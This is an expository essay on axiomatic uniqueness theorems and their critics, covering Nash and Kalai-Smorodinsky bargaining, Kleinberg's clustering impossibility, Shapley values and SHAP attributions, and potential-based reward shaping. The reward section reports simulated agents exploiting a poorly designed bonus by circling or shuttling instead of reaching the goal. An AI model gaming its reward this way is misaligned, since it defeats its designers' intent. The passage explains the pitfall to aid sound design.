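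Another reader doubted that growth maximizers violate independence, since someone with logarithmic utility satisfies independence and makes the same choices. Kendiukhov answered that the two agree only when bets multiply wealth. When bets add or subtract fixed sums, growth maximizers are indifferent to risk, while people with logarithmic utility are not. A third reader argued that the theory fails completeness instead, because no single formula covers both kinds of bet. Kendiukhov replied by using a different formula for each. The growth rate is then in per cent per round for one bet and in dollars per round for the other, so a person choosing between the two bets still needs a way to compare them.

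## Bargaining and clustering: theorems that select rival or unwanted definitions

Because each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, two people who strike a deal can't add up their gains and pick the deal with the largest total. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, looked for a rule that needs no common unit. It applies when two people could both gain by cooperating, and each gains nothing if they fail to agree. From any set of possible deals, including lotteries over deals, the rule must pick one. Nash's requirements were:

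- **Efficiency.** No available deal is better for both people than the chosen one.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the two people's gains leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, both people gain the same amount.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the unit of either person's utility doesn't change the deal. (Nash doesn't list this as an axiom, but he uses it in the proof.)
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some deals become unavailable but the chosen one does not, it remains the choice.

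The only rule that meets all of these is to choose the deal with the largest *product* of gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to him and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60, and no other swap gives a larger one. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would multiply every product by ten, so the same swap would still have the largest product.

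### Two theorems about the same bargain

Suppose Rosa and Tom can reach the deals (0, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1) and (1, 0), with Rosa's gain written first, and any mixture of these. Rosa can gain up to 1/2 while Tom still gains 1. Beyond that, every further 0.1 for her reduces his gain by 0.2. The product of their gains is largest at (1/2, 1), where it is 0.5. At (0.6, 0.8), for example, it is 0.48.

Nash's proof shows how the axioms force this answer. Doubling all of Rosa's utilities only changes their unit, and the deal becomes (1, 1). No available deal now has gains that add up to more than 2. If every division of 2 were available, this larger set would be symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency would pick (1, 1). Removing the added deals leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence it remains the choice. In the original units, it is (1/2, 1).

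Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with an axiom of *monotonicity*. Suppose new deals become available, Rosa's highest possible gain stays the same, and for each gain she might demand, Tom can now get at least as much as before. Then Tom must not end up with less. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Again only one rule satisfies all the axioms. It gives both people the same fraction of their highest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Rosa and Tom could each gain at most 1, so they gain equally and get (2/3, 2/3).

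This proof starts from a smaller set of deals instead of a larger one. If only (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and their mixtures were available, symmetry and efficiency would give each person 2/3. Adding the other deals doesn't change either person's highest possible gain, so by monotonicity neither can end up with less than 2/3. The only deal in the full set that gives both of them that much is (2/3, 2/3).

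Each rule breaks the other's axiom. In Nash's larger set, where every division is available, Tom could gain as much as 2, and both rules would choose (1/2, 1), which gives each person half of their maximum. Removing the deals that give Tom more than 1 takes away only options that were good for him. Nash's rule still gives him 1, which is now his maximum, while Rosa still gets half of hers. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes this as the long-standing criticism of Nash's axiom, that it keeps a solution from reflecting shifts in bargaining power.

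Nash's rule can also leave a player worse off when the available deals improve for him. Adding the deal (1, 0.9) to the original set lets Tom get at least as much as before for any gain of Rosa's, and more whenever she gets over 1/2. Yet Nash's rule now selects (1, 0.9), so Tom loses 0.1. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, both players' gains rise from 0.67 to about 0.92.

Nash defended independence by arguing that if two rational people would settle on a certain deal anyway, they should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue some of the others, which turns the larger problem into the smaller one. This is a fair argument when people restrict their own options. It is less convincing when someone else removes them, since Tom would never have promised to give up only his best deals if he thought they strengthened his position.

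Part of the disagreement is about what the rule is for. *Fair Bargains* doubts that independence is a compelling requirement of fair arbitration, and quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thought that people who read the axioms as rules for a fair arbitrator had misunderstood Nash's motives. Nash invited the confusion by describing the solution both as what each person should expect and as a "fair bargain". As a prediction, Nash's rule has support that doesn't come from the axioms. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns making offers, and both lose by delay. If they are equally patient, their agreement approaches the one with the largest product of gains as the time between offers shrinks, but an arbitrator who wants to be fair has no obvious reason to copy that result.

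Someone who rejects independence can still accept Nash's rule, because economists have since derived it from other axioms. But the complaint that Tom gets his whole maximum applies to the rule's answer, whichever axioms are used to derive it. A compromise between the two rules doesn't settle the matter either. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* considers requiring that each person get at least the smaller of what the two rules would give them. For Rosa and Tom, this allows every efficient deal from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). Adding independence then leaves only Nash's rule, and adding monotonicity leaves only Kalai and Smorodinsky's. As with the rival entropies, each theorem is correct, and choosing between them requires defending an axiom on other grounds.

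### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Clustering means dividing objects into groups of similar ones, given only the distances between them. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked for three properties:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the clusters.
- **Richness.** Every way of dividing the objects into clusters is the result for some set of distances.
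- **Consistency.** Shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between them doesn't change the clusters.

No method has all three properties. The proof starts with the output in which every object is alone in its cluster. By richness, some set of distances produces this output. By consistency, so does any set of distances that are all at least as large, since every distance is between clusters. Any other set of distances can be multiplied by a number large enough to make them all exceed the original ones, so the scaled distances also leave every object alone. By scale invariance, the unscaled distances give the same result. The method therefore never groups any objects, which contradicts richness.

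Excluding that odd output doesn't solve the problem, because essentially the same argument shows that no method with scale invariance and consistency can produce both a clustering and a finer version of it, in which some of the clusters are split.

Kleinberg also used *single linkage* to show that any two of the properties are compatible. This method starts with each object in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest together. If it stops at a fixed number of clusters, it fails richness. If it stops at a fixed distance, it fails scale invariance, and if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it fails consistency. The merging procedure is the same in each case, so the conflict here is only about when to stop.

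### Whether the impossibility is about clustering

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, blame the theorem on Kleinberg's formalism. The intuition behind consistency is that a clustering becomes more convincing when points within each cluster move closer together and different clusters move farther apart. Kleinberg's axiom also requires the clustering to remain better than every alternative.

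For example, eight points on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21, 30 and 31 seem to form four natural clusters, each a pair. If the last four points move 1,000 units to the right, distances within pairs stay the same and no distance between pairs shrinks. Kleinberg's axiom therefore still requires four pairs, although most people would now see two groups of four.

Ackerman and Ben-David therefore state the axioms for *measures* of how good a clustering is. Consistency then requires only that such a change not worsen the original clustering's score. One measure that meets their axioms, the relative margin, uses one point in each cluster as its centre. For every other point, it divides the distance to the point's own centre by the distance to the next nearest centre. The score is the average of these ratios for the best choice of centres, and lower is better. In the example, the move leaves the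 score of the four pairs at about 0.10 but improves that of the two groups of four from about 0.34 to less than 0.01, making the two groups the better clustering.

The intuitions behind the three axioms are therefore compatible, and the conflict came from requiring a single output. But a user who needs one clustering and picks the one with the best score is still using a method that violates Kleinberg's consistency axiom. The new axioms also leave many measures to choose from. Ackerman and Ben-David give several, based on different ideas of a cluster, and they had to add another axiom to exclude measures that treat particular objects specially.

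Changing another axiom also removes the impossibility. *A Negative Impossibility Theorem* (2013) reports a version for points in ordinary space, where richness requires only that any chosen set of points be the cluster centres for *some* data set. Some method then satisfies all the axioms. An even simpler change works when the user knows how many clusters to ask for. In *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, Zadeh and Ben-David (2012) give the method that number as an input and require richness only among clusterings with that many clusters. Single linkage then satisfies all three axioms, as does a quite different method that minimizes the sum of distances within clusters.

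### Single linkage as the only method

In *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, Carlsson and Mémoli (2010) let a method return nested clusters, along with the distance at which each pair of points joins the same cluster. They prove that single linkage is the only method that meets three conditions:

1. Two points on their own join at the distance between them.
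2. If one data set can be mapped into another without increasing any distance, no pair joins at a greater distance after the mapping than before.
3. No points join at less than the smallest distance in the data.

Single linkage joins two points at r if r is the smallest number for which someone could travel between them in hops of at most r. The proof shows that the conditions force this. The ends of each hop can be treated as a pair of points on their own, so by conditions 1 and 2 they join at r or sooner, and so do the ends of the whole journey. Conversely, if every journey between two points includes a hop longer than r, we can collapse each group of points connected by hops of at most r into a single point. The remaining points are all more than r apart, so by condition 3 they join above r. The collapse increased no distance, so by condition 2 the original points join above r too.

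Condition 2 is the strong one. *Complete linkage*, a popular rival, merges the clusters whose farthest members are closest together. Suppose A and C are 3 apart, B and C are 4 apart, and A and B are 5 apart. Complete linkage joins A to C at 3. If the distance between A and B shrinks to 2 while the other distances stay the same, A joins B first, and C joins them only at 4. Condition 2 forbids this delay, but the delay isn't obviously a mistake, since A is now closer to B than to C.

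### Chaining

Suppose seven houses stand along a road at kilometres 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 11, and a planner wants to divide them into two villages. Single linkage separates them at the widest gap, the 3 kilometres before the last house.

| Method | First village | Second village |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 11 |
| Complete linkage | 0, 1, 3, 5 | 7, 8, 11 |

Single linkage puts the house at kilometre 8 with the one at kilometre 0 rather than with its neighbour at 11, because a row of houses connects 0 and 8. Practitioners call this *chaining*, and many avoid the method mainly because of it. A hundred points spaced 1 apart in a line give the same result as a hundred points that are all 1 apart, even though the ends of the line are 99 apart.

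Carlsson and Mémoli accept the criticism. They call it undesirable that the method doesn't distinguish a dense group from a thin line, and take the preference for other methods as evidence that good clustering must depend on density. But they point out that the popular alternatives are unstable. With points at 0, 1 and 2, a version of complete linkage that merges ties together joins all three at a distance of 1. If the last point moves to 2.01, it joins the other two only at 2.01. A change of 0.01 in the data therefore changes the result by 1.01, whereas with single linkage the result never changes by more than the largest change in the distance between any two points.

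They also prove that if the data come from several separate regions, single linkage recovers the regions and the gaps between them as the sample grows. None of the conditions involves samples, so this is independent support. But it supports single linkage only as a way to find connected regions, because in the limit the clustering depends on where data can occur, not on how often. If one point in a million falls at random in the gap between two dense groups, single linkage will join the groups at a tiny distance once there is enough data.

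This is because Condition 2 covers mappings that send several points to the same place, which prevents a method from taking density into account. Carlsson and Mémoli's *Classifying Clustering Schemes* (2010) relaxed the condition to cover only mappings that keep different points distinct. Many methods then qualify, including some that take density into account and avoid chaining. The uniqueness therefore came from the same part of Condition 2 that made the method unpopular.

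Zadeh and Ben-David's theorem has a similar weak spot. It picks out single linkage by adding two properties to consistency and richness. The first is that only the order of the distances matters. The second is that two data sets must get the same clusters if they have the same minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the points. Anyone who dislikes chaining will object to the second property. On the road, the tree consists of the six gaps between neighbouring houses, so the method cannot use the 8 kilometres between the first house and the sixth.

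Zadeh and Ben-David do not expect every clustering method to have the spanning tree property, so they decline to call it an axiom. They want a catalogue of properties that helps people choose a method for a task. Their example is a folk tale that people have copied repeatedly, with small changes each time. The first and last versions may have little in common, but someone looking for a common ancestor wants them in the same cluster, and chaining puts them there. *Characterizing Properties for Q-Clustering* (2012) adds to such a catalogue by replacing the spanning tree property with a similar one, which makes Max-Sum, rather than single linkage, the only method that satisfies all the properties.

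A later result suggests that Carlsson and Mémoli's uniqueness result depended heavily on their particular conditions. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) also allow nested clusters, but they leave out the distances at which clusters join and stay closer to Kleinberg's axioms. Nesting removes the difficulty with the eight points on a line, since a method can return both the four pairs and the two groups of four. Uncountably many methods satisfy the new axioms, including a form of single linkage but not the corresponding forms of complete and average linkage.

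Kuroda and colleagues also prove that any finite number of these methods agree on every cluster that is far enough from the rest of the data, relative to its own size. For example, all of them would identify two compact villages as separate clusters if the empty road between them were long enough, but their results can differ if a row of farmhouses lies in between.

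## The Shapley value, from sharing gains to explaining model outputs

In Nash's bargaining problem, two people gain nothing unless they agree. When three or more people cooperate, some of them can usually earn something without the rest, and a fair division should presumably take this into account. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley looked for such a division when the gains are in money, which people can add up and pass to one another.

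Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sets out the problem. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives the worth of every group, meaning what its members can earn by themselves. A rule must assign each player one payment in every such game. Shapley's axioms were:

- **Efficiency.** The payments add up to the worth of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same payment.
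- **Dummy.** A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If the players take part in two games, their payments for the two together are the sums of their payments for each.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It imagines the players arriving in a random order and pays each of them the average of what they add on arrival. With n players, player i gets

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

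where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of its members. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Suppose a singer can earn 20 dollars a night alone, 80 with a pianist, 50 with a drummer and 140 with both. The pianist and the drummer earn nothing without the singer.

| Order of arrival | Singer adds | Pianist adds | Drummer adds |
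|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, pianist, drummer | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Singer, drummer, pianist | 20 | 90 | 30 |
| Pianist, singer, drummer | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| Pianist, drummer, singer | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Drummer, singer, pianist | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Drummer, pianist, singer | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **75** | **40** | **25** |

The proof splits a game into *unanimity games*, where the players earn a fixed sum if every member of a given group is present and nothing otherwise. Here, 20 dollars require only the singer, 60 more require the singer and the pianist, 30 more require the singer and the drummer, and the last 30 require all three. In each of these games, the players who aren't needed are dummies and get nothing, while the others are interchangeable and split the sum equally. By additivity, the singer gets 20 + 30 + 15 + 10 = 75, the pianist 30 + 10 = 40 and the drummer 15 + 10 = 25. Every game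 can be split this way, though some of the sums may be negative. For example, if the trio earned only 100 dollars, the last sum would be −10. The axioms therefore fix every payment, and the last step is to check that the averaging rule satisfies them.

### Doing without additivity

Serrano thinks additivity has the least ethical content of the four axioms and mainly keeps the calculation simple. This looks like a weakness, because every step of the proof depends on additivity.

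*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces the other two axioms, including linearity, with the requirement that a player's payment must not fall if the amount the player adds to each group rises or stays the same. The drummer's 25 dollars also follows from these axioms. The singer's own 20 dollars and the 60 that need only the singer and the pianist don't affect what the drummer adds to any group, so the drummer's payment would be the same without them. Removing them leaves a smaller game, with 30 dollars that need only the singer and the drummer and 30 that need all three players. The pianist adds the same amount to each group in this game as if only the last 30 existed. In that case the three players would be interchangeable and get 10 each, so the pianist gets 10 here too. The singer and the drummer are interchangeable in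 the smaller game, so they split the other 50 equally and the drummer gets 25.

*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) keeps the dummy axiom and replaces additivity with immunity to manipulation, which requires that no group can raise its members' total payment by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by reducing its own worth. People dividing money would care about this even if they had never seen Shapley's formula.

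Uniqueness also depends on the class of games. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* considers voting games, in which a group either wins (worth 1) or loses (worth 0). Among voting games where adding supporters never turns a winning group into a losing one, Shapley's axioms no longer determine a single rule. Additivity never applies, because the sum of two such games gives the group of all voters a worth of 2 and so isn't a voting game. Replacing one axiom with a variant restores uniqueness, and the rule is again Shapley's.

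The Shapley value also has independent support as a prediction. Serrano describes a bargaining procedure that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1996. In its simplest version, a randomly chosen player proposes a division. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with nothing and the others start again. When the singer proposes, the singer can keep all 140 dollars, since the other two would earn nothing without the singer. The pianist has to offer the singer 35 and the drummer 15, which is what they could expect without a pianist, and keeps 90. The drummer offers the singer 50 and the pianist 30, and keeps 60. On average the singer gets 75, the pianist 40 and the drummer 25, which are their Shapley values. The Shapley value is therefore well supported for dividing money, since several lists of axioms lead to it and so does a bargaining model that doesn't use them.

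### SHAP: input features as players

A machine-learning model might score a loan applicant on income, age and a hundred other *features*, and an applicant who gets a low score will want to know how much each one contributed. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a method for this, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the features as players and the model's output as the money they earn together. The worth of a group of features is the model's expected output when only those features of the applicant are known. Each feature's credit is its Shapley value in this game, and the credits add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

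Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a uniqueness theorem. They observed that six existing methods all explain an output as a sum of credits, and stated that only one method of this form has all three of these properties: the credits sum to the output, missing features get no credit, and a feature's credit doesn't fall if its contribution to every group of features rises or stays the same. The third property is Young's axiom. Their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), also listed symmetry, which the 2017 SHAP paper dropped as redundant.

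Symmetry isn't redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that always adding the features in the same order also satisfies the three properties. This is like always paying the musicians as if the singer arrived first and the drummer last, which gives them 20, 60 and 60 dollars in order of arrival. Restoring symmetry repairs the theorem, but Sundararajan and Najmi have a more serious objection.

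### How a model becomes a game

Shapley's theorem fixes the division once v is given. The musicians can find v by observation, because the pianist can stay at home and the others can see what they earn. A model usually needs a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what its output would be "without" the applicant's income. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "inapplicable" because the literature contains several ways of doing this, which give different credits even though each uses the Shapley value of its own game.

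Let f be the model and x the input to be explained. Two of the options are:

- **Conditional expectation.** v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], the average output over inputs that agree with x on the features in S. This is SHAP's definition.
- **Baseline.** v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), the output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take theirs from a reference input b.

In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model has two features, x and y, but its output is y² and it ignores x. Only three inputs ever occur:

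| Probability | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| about 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| about 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The output to explain is 25, and the average output is about 2.5. Learning that x is 5 identifies the input as the first row, so the expected output rises to 25 and learning y then changes nothing. If y is learned first, y gets the whole increase of 22.5. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 11.25, so x gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. If the second row is the baseline, x gets 0 and y gets 24.

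The feature x is a dummy in the model but not in the game, because learning its value changes the expected output, so no axiom has failed. Sundararajan and Najmi accept this but object that people read the axioms as statements about the *model*. An auditor who reads them this way could wrongly conclude that a lending model relies on a forbidden feature.

They found the same problem in real data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten features: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. They trained a linear model to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version still gave non-zero credit to the seven unused features, while the baseline version gave them none.

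Continuous measurements make this worse. If no other patient has exactly the same value for any feature, then each feature alone identifies the patient, and all ten features get equal credit however the model uses them. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. One remedy is to average over patients with similar values, but the credits then depend on how similar the values must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide that.

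### What the conditional version is good for

Most models can't handle missing inputs, so Lundberg and Lee average the output over the features that are still unknown, which is a natural substitute for leaving them out. The credits then describe how the expected output moves from the overall average to the actual output as the features become known one by one. In their user studies, these explanations agreed with human intuition better than those of several rival methods.

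The conditional version also considers only inputs that can occur. The baseline version mixes two inputs, and Sundararajan and Najmi concede that the mixtures can be unrealistic. For example, if the baseline for a photograph is a black image, the baseline version runs the model on photographs with some pixels blacked out.

Half the credit for x is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know what each feature *reveals* about the output, but a wrong one for someone who wants to know what the model *uses*. The answers to these two questions can even have opposite signs. Suppose the output is 100x + y, and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. The conditional version gives y a credit of about 16 for the input (1, 0) and about −8 for (1, 1), although raising y always raises the output. The credit for (1, 0) is positive because y = 0 reveals that x must be 1. These credits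 would mislead an applicant who wanted to know what to change.

In practice, people who use SHAP often compute a shortcut from Lundberg and Lee instead, which assumes the features are independent and fills in the unknown ones without regard to the known ones. This amounts to averaging the baseline version over many random baselines. It gives no credit to features the model doesn't use, but it again evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs.

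### A uniqueness theorem for the model itself

Sundararajan and Najmi wanted axioms that apply to the model directly. When features are continuous, infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms in this form, so Sundararajan and Najmi added two more. The first is that the units of a feature must not matter, so a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The second is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value must not lower its credit. They translated the problem into one about sharing costs, for which economists had already proved a uniqueness theorem, and showed that only the baseline version satisfies all six axioms (under minor technical conditions).

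This theorem also has a rival, which replaces the last axiom with *proportionality*. This axiom requires credits to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The only method that satisfies the new set of axioms is *integrated gradients*, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the output (x + y)³ at x = 5 and y = 1, the baseline version gives credits of 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, which have the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features. As with the rival bargaining solutions, the choice depends on which axiom one prefers.

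Both theorems also take the baseline as given. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as useful flexibility. A rejected applicant can't become younger, so a helpful explanation might use a baseline of the same age, which ensures that age gets no credit. But that choice of baseline would hide even a heavy reliance on age from someone investigating age discrimination.

Averaging over random baselines still requires choosing their distribution. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree and are yes half the time, and the model outputs 1 if both are yes and 0 otherwise. When the model outputs 1, the total credit to divide between the features is 0.5 if the baselines come from the data, but 0.75 if the two features are drawn separately.

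### Limits on every method of this kind

The axioms themselves can prevent a useful explanation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider all methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose credits add up to the output and are linear in the model. These two properties correspond to efficiency and additivity. They prove that for moderately rich classes of models, which neural networks easily satisfy, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The result covers common tasks such as finding out how the output responds to small changes, or whether the model depends on a spurious feature.

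A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose it outputs 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. By efficiency, the feature gets a credit of 1 whether the output is rising or falling at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the task first. Evaluating the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then work better than many more complex methods.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of features by importance when some of them are strongly correlated. It gives a computer-checked proof that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different features. Suppose a lender trains the same kind of model twice, and one version relies on income while the other relies on a nearly identical record of tax payments. If the ranking matches what each model uses, it will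 change from one model to the other. If it stays the same, it will be wrong about one of them, and if it ties the two features, it is incomplete. The problem does not come from Shapley's formula, and no choice of game avoids it.

### Corrected SHAP scores

Since 2023 Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and others have argued that SHAP's game misleads even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give an example with four equally likely inputs:

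| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The task is to explain the output in the last row. The output can't change as long as feature 1 stays at 1, so feature 1 seems to matter most. But its SHAP score is 0, because learning its value first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, learning it after feature 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and the two effects cancel. Feature 2 gets 0.25. The baseline version does no better with the first row as its baseline, since it credits feature 1 with 0.5 and feature 2 with 1.

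Like Sundararajan and Najmi, Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the game, not the Shapley value, a diagnosis that *The Explanation Game* (2025) repeats. They keep the formula but define a new v, in which a group of features is worth 1 if fixing their values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then gets all the credit. They prove that a feature scores zero in this game exactly when it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output. This result is reassuring but isn't independent support, because it was one of the properties they had set out to secure.

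The new game has free choices too. For numerical outputs, the user has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. In the example, if differences of up to 0.5 don't count, fixing feature 2 is also enough, and the two features each get half the credit. The guarantee also has to hold for every conceivable input, so a feature can get credit because of a combination of values that never occurs in practice.

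The corrected scores are also NP-hard to compute for some classifiers whose ordinary SHAP scores a computer can find quickly, so no known fast method always works. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tested a change to the SHAP tool that needs less computation, which replaces the model with a check of whether the output stays the same. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total, the original tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified tool never did. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so these figures don't show how often the problem arises elsewhere. The modified tool also lacks the full correction's guarantee.

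*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that two classifiers that always agree get the same corrected scores, and advises against the existing definition. The exact conditional and baseline versions also have this property, but Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's fast approximation for neural networks, does not. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Deep SHAP can divide the credit for a product of three equal features as 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and that which feature gets the half depends on which two the network multiplies first.

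These criticisms have not displaced SHAP. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, an April 2026 overview by the same three researchers, still described SHAP as ubiquitous and presented the corrected scores as an alternative under development.

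## Reward functions and the changes that leave behaviour the same

A robot has to choose a series of actions, and each choice affects what it can do next. In reinforcement learning, designers train such a system by giving it a number, the *reward*, after every step. The reward is supposed to express what the designers want, so alignment researchers would like to know which features of it affect behaviour. Rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour, but a small change to the numbers can also reverse what the system does.

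The standard setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the *return* from rewards r_0, r_1, r_2, … is r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … A *policy* specifies how the agent acts in each state, possibly at random, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

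### Adding a potential

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn, but these can lead to unintended behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles near the starting point.

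Three states are enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move between home and a bridge, and between the bridge and an office. Arriving at the office earns 10, and the robot then stays there. With γ = 0.9, going straight from home to the office has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the office, that return rises to 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7. But moving back and forth between home and the bridge forever has a return of about 15.8, so a robot that maximises its return never reaches the office.

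Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that never causes this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. On the way to the office the added rewards come to

[0.9Φ(bridge) − Φ(home)] + 0.9[0.9Φ(office) − Φ(bridge)] + 0.81[0.9Φ(office) − Φ(office)] + …

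Everything cancels except −Φ(home). For example, with potentials of 0 for home, 10 for the bridge and 20 for the office, the robot gains 9 on its first step and 8 on its second, then loses 2 at every step it spends at the office. After discounting, the gains and losses each total 16.2, so they cancel. Shuttling between home and the bridge also adds nothing, because the robot gains 9 on the way out and loses a discounted 9 on the way back. Every path from the same starting state gets the same total added reward, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

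The potentials can also make learning much easier. If each potential equals the best return from its state (9 at home, 10 at the bridge and 0 at the office), every correct step earns 0 and every wrong step earns less. The robot can then find the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the robot, but Klassen notes that they suggest what a good potential should approximate.

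Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change the best behaviour in some environment. If a bonus doesn't come from a potential, two paths from the same state can have different total bonuses. One can then choose the environment and the original reward so that the path with the smaller bonus is slightly better, and adding the bonus will make the other path better.

"Every environment" is a strong condition, since it includes environments where the robot can jump from home to the office. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) weakened it in *Calculus on MDPs* by letting the designer know that certain moves are impossible. They proved that potentials are still the only safe addition as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two next states that remain possible. The uniqueness result therefore holds without absurd environments, provided the designer doesn't know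 everything about the environment. In the example, a designer who does know everything can safely add a penalty for staying at home, because staying there was already a bad option.

### What the data leave open

Designers can infer a reward function from what people do or say they prefer, instead of writing one themselves. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between reward functions would remain undetected even with unlimited data from a known environment. The table gives some of their results.

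| Data | Differences that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices by an agent that usually, but not always, takes the better action | Potentials, and shifts of reward between chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potentials that are equal in all starting states, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
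| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible moves |

We can learn more from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones. If someone always picks the option with the higher return, we learn only which return is higher. Skalse and colleagues assume that someone whose choices are noisy picks option 2 over option 1 with probability e^G₂ / (e^G₁ + e^G₂), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns. Picking option 2 in 73 per cent of cases then means that its return is higher by 1, and 88 per cent means that it is higher by 2. We can infer the size of the gap this way only if the person's choices follow this formula.

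Moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action can leave behaviour the same in training but change it in use. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 5 in either state has the same average as 1,005 in the first and −995 in the second, so the choices of an agent maximizing expected return don't distinguish them. If the designer then uses the second version where the first state comes up 60 per cent of the time, the action appears to be worth 205 instead of 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, the value inferred from such choices can be anything at all in a new environment where the action's probabilities are different. Adding a potential leaves optimal behaviour the same in both environments.

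Economists face the same ambiguity when they infer workers' preferences from their job choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that economists' usual model, which attributes random-looking choices to unobserved shocks, predicts the same choices as a popular machine-learning model, which attributes them to a bonus for acting randomly. Researchers in both fields find that the reward is identifiable only up to a potential, but because the models are equivalent, this is a single result and not independent confirmation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite to much more general sets of states and actions.

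### Measuring the distance between two rewards

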